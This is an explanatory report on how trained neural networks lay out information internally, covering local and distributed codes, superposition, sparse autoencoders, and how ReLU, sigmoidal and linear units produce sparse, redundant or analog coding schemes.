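# Distinguishing Internal Representational Formats in Trained Neural Networks

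## What a representational format is

An artificial neural network is a chain of numerical operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on some task. A trained network holds information about its current input and about the world that its training data came from. Its representational format is how that information is laid out in its activations and weights, as distinct from the information's content. Two networks can both tell red from blue but differ in format. One may have a single unit for red, while the other has a pattern over hundreds of units, none of which means red by itself. The difference matters in interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, because each of its tools is designed to find information in a particular kind of place.

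*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the most straightforward scheme, which uses one computing element for each entity, a "local representation". It contrasts this with schemes that have no such one-to-one match. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Mallory argues that a single language model contains several formats at once, some in directions in activation space and others in the distances between activations. On his account, a dimension along which activations vary belongs to the format only if later operations are sensitive to it.

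### From inputs to an activation vector

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. For a whole layer:

$$h = \varphi(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, each row of $W$ holds one unit's weights, $b$ holds the biases, and $\varphi$ is the activation function, which acts on each unit's total separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 0.5), since 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. For the inputs (0.5, 1), the total is −0.5, so the output is 0.

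A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the activation vector $h$ is the list of these numbers for the layer. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes a layer of $d$ units as a $d$-dimensional space in which each unit is an axis and each input maps to one point. In a plain feedforward network, later layers receive information about the input only through that point.

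### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, that the network represents and that later layers can use. Features are harder to define exactly, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. Calling any function of the input a feature is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". Restricting features to concepts humans understand would leave some out, since a network that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure nobody has yet understood. The paper uses a third, slightly circular definition, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

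Much of interpretability research assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature $i$ has a vector $W_i$, and when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. This sum is linear in the strengths, but each strength can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input, such as whether a picture contains a dog. One reason to expect features to be directions is that a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out such a feature in one step.

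There is also some direct evidence. In word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with images, adding an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball. The result resembled the vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the resemblance exceeded a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. This is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the older work on words.

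### Four objects under four codes

Suppose a layer must represent a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, using units that are either on (1) or off (0). The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four kinds of code for this kind of problem in 1989, and Olah (2023) applied them to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. Thorpe used sixteen objects, four shapes in four colours, and the patterns below are a smaller version of his example.

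| Object | Local | Semi-local | Semi-distributed | Highly distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1000 | 1010 | 110 110 | 00 |
| Red square | 0100 | 1001 | 110 011 | 11 |
| Blue circle | 0010 | 0110 | 011 110 | 10 |
| Blue square | 0001 | 0101 | 011 011 | 01 |

In the local code each object has its own unit. The semi-local code has units for red, blue, circle and square, and every object switches on two of them.

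The semi-distributed code uses three units for colour and three for shape. Red activates the first and second colour units, and blue activates the second and third. The second unit is on for either colour, so its activity alone can't be used to tell which colour is present. Six units are more than two colours and two shapes need, and the code saves units only with larger sets. For example, four units form six pairs, enough to represent six colours.

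The highly distributed code needs only two units. One is on for red squares and blue circles, the other for squares. Neither unit carries colour by itself, so a reader has to compare the two. Equal values mean red, and unequal values mean blue. A code with one unit for colour and one for shape would be just as short, but each unit would then have its own meaning. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) uses the same two-cell code to show that a system can hold two independent bits although no single cell carries the first. Recoding the complete states in this way preserves every answer the system gives, so in that paper's setting no behavioural test can exclude such an encoding, and finding the format requires examining the system's internal states.

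The codes also differ in what the next layer can compute from them. Suppose a unit in that layer should switch on for red circles and blue squares but stay off for the other two objects. Weights of (1, 0, 0, 1) achieve this on the local code, but no weights can on the semi-local code. There, the unit's totals for the two wanted objects add up to $w_{red} + w_{circle} + w_{blue} + w_{square}$, and so do its totals for the two unwanted ones, so the wanted totals can't both be above a threshold while the unwanted totals are both below it. However, the semi-local code makes colour available through a single connection, whatever the shape.

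Representing several objects at once causes a different problem. The local code represents a red circle and a blue square together as 1001, which is unambiguous. The semi-local code represents that pair as 1111, but it also represents a red square and a blue circle as 1111, so the code can't distinguish the two pairs. Bau recounts that Hinton's group had encountered the same problem with points on a plane. If one group of units encodes $x$ and another encodes $y$, then when two points are encoded at once, it is unclear which $x$ belongs to which $y$.

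### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that Thorpe's codes vary in two ways, composition and superposition, rather than along the single scale from local to distributed that Thorpe's labels suggest. Composition means describing an object by combining separate features, such as a colour and a shape. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The local code uses neither, and the semi-local code uses only composition. The highly distributed code uses only superposition. Its features are whole objects, as in the local code, but it represents four of them in two dimensions. The semi-distributed code uses both composition and superposition in its larger version, where there are more colours than colour units.

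Composition and superposition draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. A set of $m$ on/off units has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. Objects that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the same units can represent $2^m$ of them. Ten units can therefore represent ten freely combining features or 1,024 mutually exclusive objects (counting the pattern with every unit off). Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, fall between these extremes. Most of their combinations almost never occur, so the network can use the idle patterns for further features.

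Elhage and colleagues showed this in small models trained to compress a list of synthetic features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then reconstruct the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When the features were dense, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

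Interference between features is easy to calculate for a pentagon of five arrows of length one, spaced 72° apart, with a bias of −0.31. A single active feature scores 1 along its own arrow, about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the remaining two. The bias and the ReLU together remove everything except the true feature, which is reduced to 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are active, each scores only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and is set to zero after the bias and ReLU, while the absent feature between them scores 0.62 and stays positive. This interference is tolerable only if such features are rarely active together.

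Elhage and colleagues' exact criterion for superposition in a linear representation is that the matrix $W^TW$ is not invertible, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. Applying the criterion requires knowing the features. The researchers had specified them by hand in their toy models, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and they write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

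### The choice of axes

People also call a representation distributed in a third sense, which Olah regards as trivial: it may be an undistributed code seen from rotated axes. Take the local code, in which the red circle is (1, 0, 0, 0). One rotation of the four-dimensional space turns the four objects into

- red circle: (½, ½, ½, ½)
- red square: (½, −½, ½, −½)
- blue circle: (½, ½, −½, −½)
- blue square: (½, −½, −½, ½)

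Every unit now helps represent every object, and no unit has a meaning of its own. The rotation has lost no information, because the four vectors are still perpendicular and of length one. A linear readout with weights (½, −½, ½, −½) gives exactly 1 for the red square and 0 for every other object. In general, as Elhage and colleagues note, codes with orthogonal feature vectors are equivalent for a linear readout, so a code can be as distributed as possible and contain no superposition.

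Whether the units' own axes deserve attention depends on what the network does with the vector. If the next operation only multiplies the vector by weights, rotating the vector and applying the reverse rotation to those weights changes the coordinates but not the network's output, so nothing favours one set of axes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, and give as examples word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which each layer adds its output).

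An activation function breaks the symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU leaves the red square's original vector (0, 1, 0, 0) unchanged but turns the rotated version into (½, 0, ½, 0). This makes the axes special and encourages features to line up with them. The same applies to units in convolutional image networks and in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that apply an activation function between two sets of weights. Superposition can override this tendency. Even with a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

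### What a search for features assumes

The simplest way to look for features is to inspect neurons one at a time and note which inputs activate them. This method assumes that features lie on the axes, so it works on the local and semi-local codes but fails on the rotated one, although the rotated code is no more complicated.

A linear probe does not require that assumption. It is a weighted sum that researchers fit to predict a property they have named in advance, but it can succeed too easily. On the local code, a probe for "red" works perfectly by adding the first two units, but Olah doubts that such a network should count as having a feature for red, since it only has units for particular objects.

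A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no named property. It is a second, separately trained network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $h$. Training penalises both the gap between $\hat h$ and $h$ and the amount of activity in $f$. Each entry of $f$, together with its column of $W_d$, is a latent, a candidate feature with a direction of its own. The method belongs to a longer tradition of sparse coding. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment on word vectors in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group: they were right 57% of the time with groups drawn from the raw coordinates and 71% with groups drawn from a sparse code.

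An SAE assumes that features are directions, that they add, and that few are active at once. The highly distributed code violates the second assumption. Its pattern for a red square, 11, is also the sum of its patterns for a blue circle and a blue square, so the vector alone does not determine which is present.

A researcher who knew the format could choose the tool accordingly. Formats may differ in quantities that can be measured without knowing the features: how many units are active, what values they take, and how many connections are needed to read the code. Such a statistic, or a set of them, is a signature of the format. In the small example, averaged over the four objects, a quarter of the units are active in the local code, half in the semi-local code, two thirds in the semi-distributed code, and half in the highly distributed code. Activity alone therefore cannot separate the semi-local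 code from the highly distributed one, but the number of connections can. A detector for red needs one connection in the semi-local code, whereas in the highly distributed code no single unit can detect red, so the network needs an intermediate layer that reads both units. All four codes use the values 0 and 1, but the rotated local code uses +½ and −½ and keeps every unit active all the time.

Whether a representation looks local or distributed depends on the inputs as well as the axes. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one unit per letter of the alphabet. The representation looks local when the network is shown one letter, because one unit is active, and distributed when it is shown two, because two are active, though the network has not changed. A count of active units is therefore evidence about format only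 when considered with the set of inputs that produced it.

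## How the activation function shapes the code

An activation function that acts on each unit separately gives a layer preferred axes, but it doesn't determine how many units carry a given piece of information. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) analyzed this question mathematically for wide classification networks and found that the same kind of task leads to three different formats, depending on whether the units are linear, sigmoidal (S-shaped) or ReLU. The revised abstract of a peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025 (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2025), reports the same dependence on the activation function.

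In their terminology, a neuron's code is the subset of classes that activate it. With three classes, a neuron with the code 1-1-0 is active for classes 0 and 1 and inactive for class 2. A coding scheme is the collection of codes in a population of neurons. They distinguish three schemes.

| Coding scheme | Definition | Units that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Analog | All neurons respond to all classes, but with different strengths | Linear |
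| Redundant | A large group of neurons shares each code | Sigmoidal |
| Sparse | Only a few neurons have codes | ReLU |

The sparse scheme resembles a local code for classes, while the other two are distributed.

### Why a similarity kernel cannot separate the schemes

Researchers often describe a layer by its kernel, which measures how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of inputs:

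$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(x)\,h_i(x')$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons and $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that two very different layers can have the same kernel up to an overall scale. In a layer of 100 neurons with two classes, for example, each class could activate a single neuron of its own at value $v$, with the other 98 neurons always off. Alternatively, each class could activate its own half of the neurons at value $u$.

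| | One neuron per class | Half the neurons per class |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, two inputs from the same class | $v^2/100$ | $50u^2/100$ |
| Kernel, two inputs from different classes | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons active on each input | 1 | 50 |
| Neurons ever active | 2 | 100 |

The kernels are identical when $v^2 = 50u^2$. If $u$ is 1, $v$ is about 7.07, and both kernels are 0.5 within a class and 0 between classes. They match because one layer's activations are then a rotation of the other's. The kernel depends only on the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them, and rotation preserves both.

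The two versions also produce the same output. A single neuron with activation $v$ and outgoing weight $a$ contributes $av$. Fifty neurons, each with activation $v/\sqrt{50}$ and outgoing weight $a/\sqrt{50}$, contribute the same total, and their squared outgoing weights sum to $a^2$, the same as for the single neuron.

Kernels can also differ when the computation is the same. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) write the kernel (without the factor $1/N$) as a sum with one term per neuron. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but quadruples that neuron's term. They studied small ReLU networks that solve XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. After adding redundant neurons, they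 obtained networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated kernels.

Telling the formats apart therefore requires statistics of single neurons, such as how many neurons respond to each class and how strongly. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks on the same two-class task, each with 500 neurons and 500 training inputs. The three kernels looked similar, but the activations of individual neurons showed three different schemes.

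### The network and its weights

The networks in the theory are fully connected, which means that every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. There is one output for each class, and output $r$ is

$$f_r(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^r\,\varphi(z_i(x))$$

where $z_i(x)$ is neuron $i$'s total before the activation function $\varphi$, and $a_i^r$ is its readout weight, the weight from neuron $i$ to output $r$.

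The factor $1/N$ forces the hidden layer to learn about the task. If the readout weights and activations were unrelated random numbers of ordinary size, most of the $N$ products would cancel and their sum would be around $\sqrt{N}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ would give a usable output, so the network could fit its targets with almost no change to its hidden layers. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Dividing by $N$ instead leaves an output of only about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the activations must line up with the readout weights for the output to reach targets near 1. Large readout weights could undo this effect, so the researchers penalise these weights more heavily as the training set grows.

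Instead of following a single training run, van Meegen and Sompolinsky study a probability distribution over all possible weights $\Theta$, the Bayesian posterior:

$$P(\Theta) \propto P_0(\Theta)\,e^{-\mathcal{L}(\Theta)/T}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is half the sum of squared errors on the training set, and $T$ is the temperature. The prior $P_0$ is a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight, so it favours small weights. As the temperature approaches zero, only weights that fit the training data have appreciable probability, and the prior determines which of those are most likely.

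The calculation becomes exact as the number of neurons, the input dimension and the number of training inputs go to infinity together, while the numbers of classes and layers stay fixed. To test it, the researchers sampled from the posterior of finite networks at a low temperature. The sampler moves step by step through the space of weights, so it also shows whether a neuron keeps its code over time.

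The toy task uses mutually perpendicular inputs with randomly assigned labels. Half of the inputs belong to class 0, a quarter to class 1 and a quarter to class 2. The inputs contain no class structure, so any class structure in the activations must come from learning.

### Linear units: analog coding

A linear unit outputs its total input unchanged. With linear units, the readout weights follow a Gaussian distribution across neurons. A neuron with readout weights $a$ has average activations $YU^{-1}a$ on the training inputs, where $Y$ contains the targets and $U$ is the covariance matrix of the readout weights. The neuron's response to each class is a weighted combination of its readout weights. The readout weights vary continuously across neurons, so the responses do too, and the population contains no distinct groups.

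An experiment with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and 200 training inputs confirmed this. The last hidden layer showed clear analog coding, but the class structure was barely visible in the first. In the theory, the learned part of the first layer's kernel in a two-layer network is smaller by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the number of training inputs. This factor is about 0.07 for 200 inputs.

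Distinct groups do not form because linear layers are rotationally symmetric. Rotating the last hidden layer changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights, so every rotated version of a solution is equally probable. Only a tiny fraction of these versions give each class its own neuron. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) similarly notes that, in brains, a penalty on squared weights or activity preserves this symmetry, whereas requiring firing rates to be nonnegative breaks it.

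### Sigmoidal units: redundant coding

The outputs of the sigmoidal units in the theory rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Each of these neurons has one of a few possible sets of readout weights, instead of weights drawn from one continuous distribution. All neurons with the same set share a code.

One network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained on 500 inputs, with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others. Four codes appeared. Most neurons had the code 1-1-0, 1-0-1 or 0-1-1, and a small group had 1-1-1. Neurons with the code 1-1-0 had positive readout weights for classes 0 and 1 and a negative one for class 2. Activations still varied considerably around each code's average, and in the theory this variation doesn't disappear in larger networks, so the readout weights show the coding scheme more clearly than the activations do.

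The set of codes depends on the numbers used as targets. The researchers kept the target for the correct class at 1 and raised the target for the wrong classes:

- At 0.1, all six codes with one or two active classes were present.
- At 0.3, the codes 0-1-0 and 0-0-1 had disappeared.
- At 0.4, 1-0-0 had disappeared too, leaving the three codes with two active classes.
- At 0.5, the code 1-1-1 appeared.

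The inputs had the same labels throughout, so a network's codes can reflect an arbitrary choice in training as well as the task. The network also doesn't minimise the number of codes. At 0.5, the theory has solutions with three codes, but these are far less probable than the one with four.

Temperature also affects the code. At 0.08 or above, the network had no codes and the readout weights formed a single peak. Codes appeared in some neurons at 0.07, and the full scheme was present at 0.01.

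### ReLU units: sparse coding

With ReLU units, the network relies almost entirely on a few outlier neurons to distinguish the classes. The toy experiment again used one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 500 training inputs, this time with a target of −0.5 for the wrong classes. Three outliers emerged, one for each class. Each had a positive readout weight for its own class and negative weights for the other two. The other 497 neurons had nearly the same readout weights and carried little information about the class.

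A single neuron can have such a large effect because both its activation and its readout weight grow like $\sqrt{N}$. Their product is of order $N$, which cancels the factor $1/N$ in the output. For 500 neurons, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 22, so the outliers are easy to see in a histogram of readout weights or activations.

Comparing sums of squared weights helps explain why sigmoidal units don't do the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by $\sqrt{N}$ multiplies its positive outputs by $\sqrt{N}$. One neuron with incoming and readout weights $\sqrt{N}$ times as large can therefore replace $N$ identical neurons without changing the sum of squared weights. A sigmoidal unit can't output more than 1, so a single one would need a readout weight of order $N$, which adds a term of order $N^2$ to the sum. Using all $N$ neurons adds only about $N$. This comparison shows that ReLU units can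 concentrate the code without increasing the sum, but not that they must. The evidence that they must comes from the full calculation and from the sampling runs, in which the code became sparser as the penalty on the weights fell.

In this theory, "sparse" means that only a few neurons are informative about the class. The other 497 still have ordinary activations, so counting active neurons could miss the scheme entirely. In the ReLU network described in *ReLU, Sparseness, and the Encoding of Optic Flow in Neural Networks*, by contrast, more than 94% of the neurons in every hidden layer except the first never responded to any test input. That network estimated a camera's own motion from moving images.

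### Symmetry breaking

Swapping two neurons along with all their weights never changes a network's output. The posterior is therefore the same for all neurons, and the task doesn't determine which neurons receive which code. The 500-neuron ReLU network has about 124 million equally good ways to assign three classes to three different neurons.

A particular network still settles on one assignment. In the last layer of the sigmoidal and ReLU networks, the possible readout weights form separate peaks, with very improbable values between them. A neuron would have to pass through those values to move to another peak, so it keeps its code for as long as the sampler runs. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because each state lacks a symmetry that the underlying rules have. In linear networks, the readout weights follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no such gaps, so they drift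 through the whole range during sampling.

In a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, neurons in the last layer kept their codes, but those in the first layer switched between codes. The collection of codes stayed the same, and the first and last samples matched after the researchers reordered the neurons. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, each layer had three outliers, which kept their codes. Two trained networks may therefore have matching population statistics even when no individual neuron has the same role in both.

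### Handwritten digits and photographs

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also trained networks on 100 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The linear network had two hidden layers, while the sigmoidal and ReLU networks had one. Each network used the same coding scheme as on the toy task, and the schemes largely carried over to new images. The linear network's code remained analog, and each of the ReLU network's three outlier neurons still responded to its own digit. The sigmoidal network's code remained redundant, with deviations on some of the test images.

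All three networks made smaller errors than a baseline with random, unlearned features, mostly because their predictions varied less from one sample of weights to another. The average prediction was hardly better than the baseline's, and in the linear case the two were identical. A clear coding scheme is therefore weak evidence that a network has found features that help it generalise.

The results on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, are stronger evidence for this point. A sigmoidal network with one hidden layer, trained on 100 greyscale images from three classes, had the same redundant code on its training images as the MNIST network. On test images the code disappeared, and the predictions were almost random. Someone who examined only the training images would have found a clean code for three classes that the network couldn't reliably recognise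 in new images.

More data helped. A sigmoidal network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on all 50,000 images and ten classes, reached 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Its redundant code was clear on the training images and carried over to the test images to varying degrees. The preprint doesn't include a similar CIFAR10 experiment with ReLU units.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

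People normally train networks with gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss for a limited time, rather than by sampling from a posterior. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested a version of this on the toy task by removing the noise from their training procedure. Sigmoidal networks usually reached the same redundant scheme, though from some starting points a few neurons ended up with a different code. ReLU networks also developed codes, but these were less sparse than in the sampled networks from every starting point they tested. They suspect that gradient descent gets stuck in solutions that noise would have allowed it to leave. The prediction of one outlier per class is therefore the part of the theory least likely to hold exactly in ordinary networks.

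The networks in this test still had a penalty on the readout weights that grew with the size of the training set. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think this penalty is crucial and, to their knowledge, uncommon in practice, which they suggest is one reason nobody had reported these schemes before.

Networks trained without that penalty provide some independent evidence. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. Some networks used ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Nearly all the tanh neurons learned to respond to the difference between the two classes. The ReLU neurons were more varied, and some responded mainly to one cluster within a class.

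Alleman and colleagues explain this by the way gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights $w$:

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\,\varphi'(w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the error on training input $x_i$ multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight, and $\varphi'$ is the slope of the activation function. The slope of ReLU is zero when a neuron's total input is negative, so a ReLU neuron learns only from training inputs that already activate it. A neuron that initially responds to one cluster becomes more specialised in it. The slope of tanh is greatest near zero, so a tanh neuron learns most from inputs to which it doesn't yet respond strongly, which evens out its responses within a class.

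The effect also depends on the task. When the clusters were arranged as in XOR, neither tanh nor ReLU networks had a hidden layer organised by class. Adding enough noise to the inputs during training made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

These results support the general claim that S-shaped units spread class information widely while ReLU units specialise. They don't confirm the exact coding schemes, because Alleman and colleagues' ReLU neurons specialised in clusters within a class, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky's toy task has no such clusters. The activation function isn't the only influence on the outcome. The editor's evaluation of *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, which models networks learning two-way classifications, also lists a network's initial connections.

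The theory also describes networks that differ considerably from language models. It assumes fully connected layers, and its exact results for ReLU cover only a single hidden layer. It doesn't analyse GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU popular in transformer language models. Most importantly, the number of classes stays fixed while the number of neurons grows without limit. A network with three classes and 500 neurons doesn't need superposition, so the theory can't predict how the activation function affects a layer that has more features than neurons.

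## Density of activity and of features

"Density" can mean the fraction of a layer's units that are active at once or the number of features the layer represents per dimension. A layer with a separate unit for each of 100 features has one feature per dimension, whether one unit or all 100 are active. The two quantities are linked because a layer can usually represent more features than it has dimensions only if few features are active at once.

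### How much of a layer is active

A unit's activation density is the share of inputs on which it is active. A ReLU unit with a positive output on 30 of 1,000 inputs has a density of 0.03. To describe how much of a layer a single input activates, neuroscientists often use population sparseness, which Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced for firing rates:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

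Here $n$ is the number of units and $r_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. If 5 of 100 units have the value 1 and the rest are 0, the mean and the mean square are both 0.05, so $a = 0.05^2/0.05 = 0.05$. If all 100 units have the value 1, then $a = 1$. When all active units have the same value, $a$ is the fraction of units that are active, so a lower $a$ means sparser activity.

When the values differ, $a$ gives more weight to the large ones. In an idealised version of van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU network with 500 neurons, the outlier for the current class has the value 22.4 (the square root of 500) and the other 499 neurons have the value 1. Every neuron is active, but $a$ is about 0.54. The outlier lowers $a$, but few people would guess from 0.54 that a single neuron identifies the class.

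The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. In the rotated local code, the red circle is (½, ½, ½, ½), which gives $a = 1$. The red square is (½, −½, ½, −½), whose mean is zero, so $a = 0$ even though all four units are equally active in both cases. Using absolute values fixes this example, but in a space without a privileged basis, such as the residual stream, the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

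### How many directions the activity fills

The participation ratio doesn't depend on the axes. It uses the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how the units vary together across inputs. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

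If the variance is the same along $k$ directions and zero along the others, the ratio is $k$. The ratio equals the population sparseness formula applied to the eigenvalues, multiplied by the number of dimensions.

The participation ratio adds information about correlations between units. If 100 units always rise and fall together by the same amount, population sparseness can be 1, and the participation ratio is also 1 because all the variation lies along a single line. If the 100 units vary independently and equally, the participation ratio is 100.

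However, like the kernel, the participation ratio can't distinguish a local code from a rotated version of it. When the four coloured shapes from the start of this report are shown equally often, both codes have a ratio of 3. The semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed codes all have a ratio of 2.

The ratio also can't exceed the number of dimensions, because a covariance matrix has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the layer has neurons. It therefore can't reveal superposition. Suppose a layer represents five independent, equally common features as a pentagon in two dimensions. The variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so the ratio is 2, the same as for two perpendicular features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar limit in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* when they tried to use the eigenvalues of feature co-occurrence matrices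 to find SAE latents that belonged together.

### Dimensions per feature

In toy models, where the feature directions are known, Elhage and colleagues measured the average share of a dimension that each feature receives:

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions, and the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $W$, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. These lengths are about 1 for features the model represents and about 0 for features it drops, so the sum is roughly the number of features represented. For a pentagon of five unit vectors in two dimensions, $D^* = 2/5 = 0.4$, and the inverse is 2.5 features per dimension.

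"Toy Models of Superposition" describes models trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, with varying feature sparsity. As the features became sparser, $D^*$, the number of dimensions per feature, fell unevenly, staying close to 1 and then close to ½ over wide ranges of sparsity. The value ½ corresponds to pairs of features that point in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

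A second measure assigns a dimensionality to each feature separately:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The vector $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including $i$ itself, projects onto that direction. In the pentagon, feature $i$ contributes 1, its two neighbours about 0.095 each, and the two opposite features about 0.65 each. The total is 2.5, so $D_i$ is again 0.4. In the trained models, the values of $D_i$ for many features clustered at fractions that matched simple shapes, such as ⅔ for a triangle in a plane and ¾ for a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features in the shape. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

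Both measures need to be checked against the lengths of the vectors. If the pentagon's arrows all had length 1.1, $D^*$ would be 0.33 although the arrangement was the same, while $D_i$ would still be 0.4. However, $D_i$ can assign a whole dimension to a feature that the model has effectively dropped. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example with two perpendicular features of length 1 and a third, lying between them, whose length is around a millionth. The third feature scores 1.0 because the paper's formula has $W_i$ in the denominator instead of $\hat W_i$. The original formula gives it a score close to zero, but would still give 1 to a negligible feature perpendicular to all the others, so the paper's advice to check $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ directly is sound for both versions.

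### Why sparse inputs lead to superposition

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest example exactly, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model stores them in opposite directions, as $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads the first back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

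This works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case they cancel, $h$ is 0, and the model reads both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. The alternative is to dedicate the dimension to one feature and always read the other as absent, which has an expected error of $p$. Superposition is therefore better whenever $p$ is below ½. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.02 with superposition and 0.1 without it. This comparison slightly favors superposition, since a model that dropped a feature could guess its average value instead of 0. Superposition has a lower error than that model when $p$ is below ⅓.

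A linear readout of $h$ can explain only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, because the other feature contributes half the variance of $h$. With the ReLU, the share is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 89% at $p = 0.1$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear operation could read almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues give the general version of this argument. If each of $n$ features is absent with probability $S$, the model's loss is

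$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)S^{n-1}L_1 + S^n L_0$$

where $L_k$ collects the losses on inputs with exactly $k$ features present. As the features become sparser, $L_0$ and $L_1$ dominate. When only one feature is present, the ReLU and a negative bias can remove the interference, as in the earlier pentagon example. With five features that are each present half the time, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. The figure falls to 20% when each feature is present 10% of the time and to 2% when each is present 1% of the time. A purely linear model has no way to filter out interference, so it never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

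An individual feature's density also affects how much room the model gives it. In one experiment, five features that were each present 5% of the time formed a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the arrangement changed abruptly, and the model dropped that feature and placed the other four in two opposite pairs.

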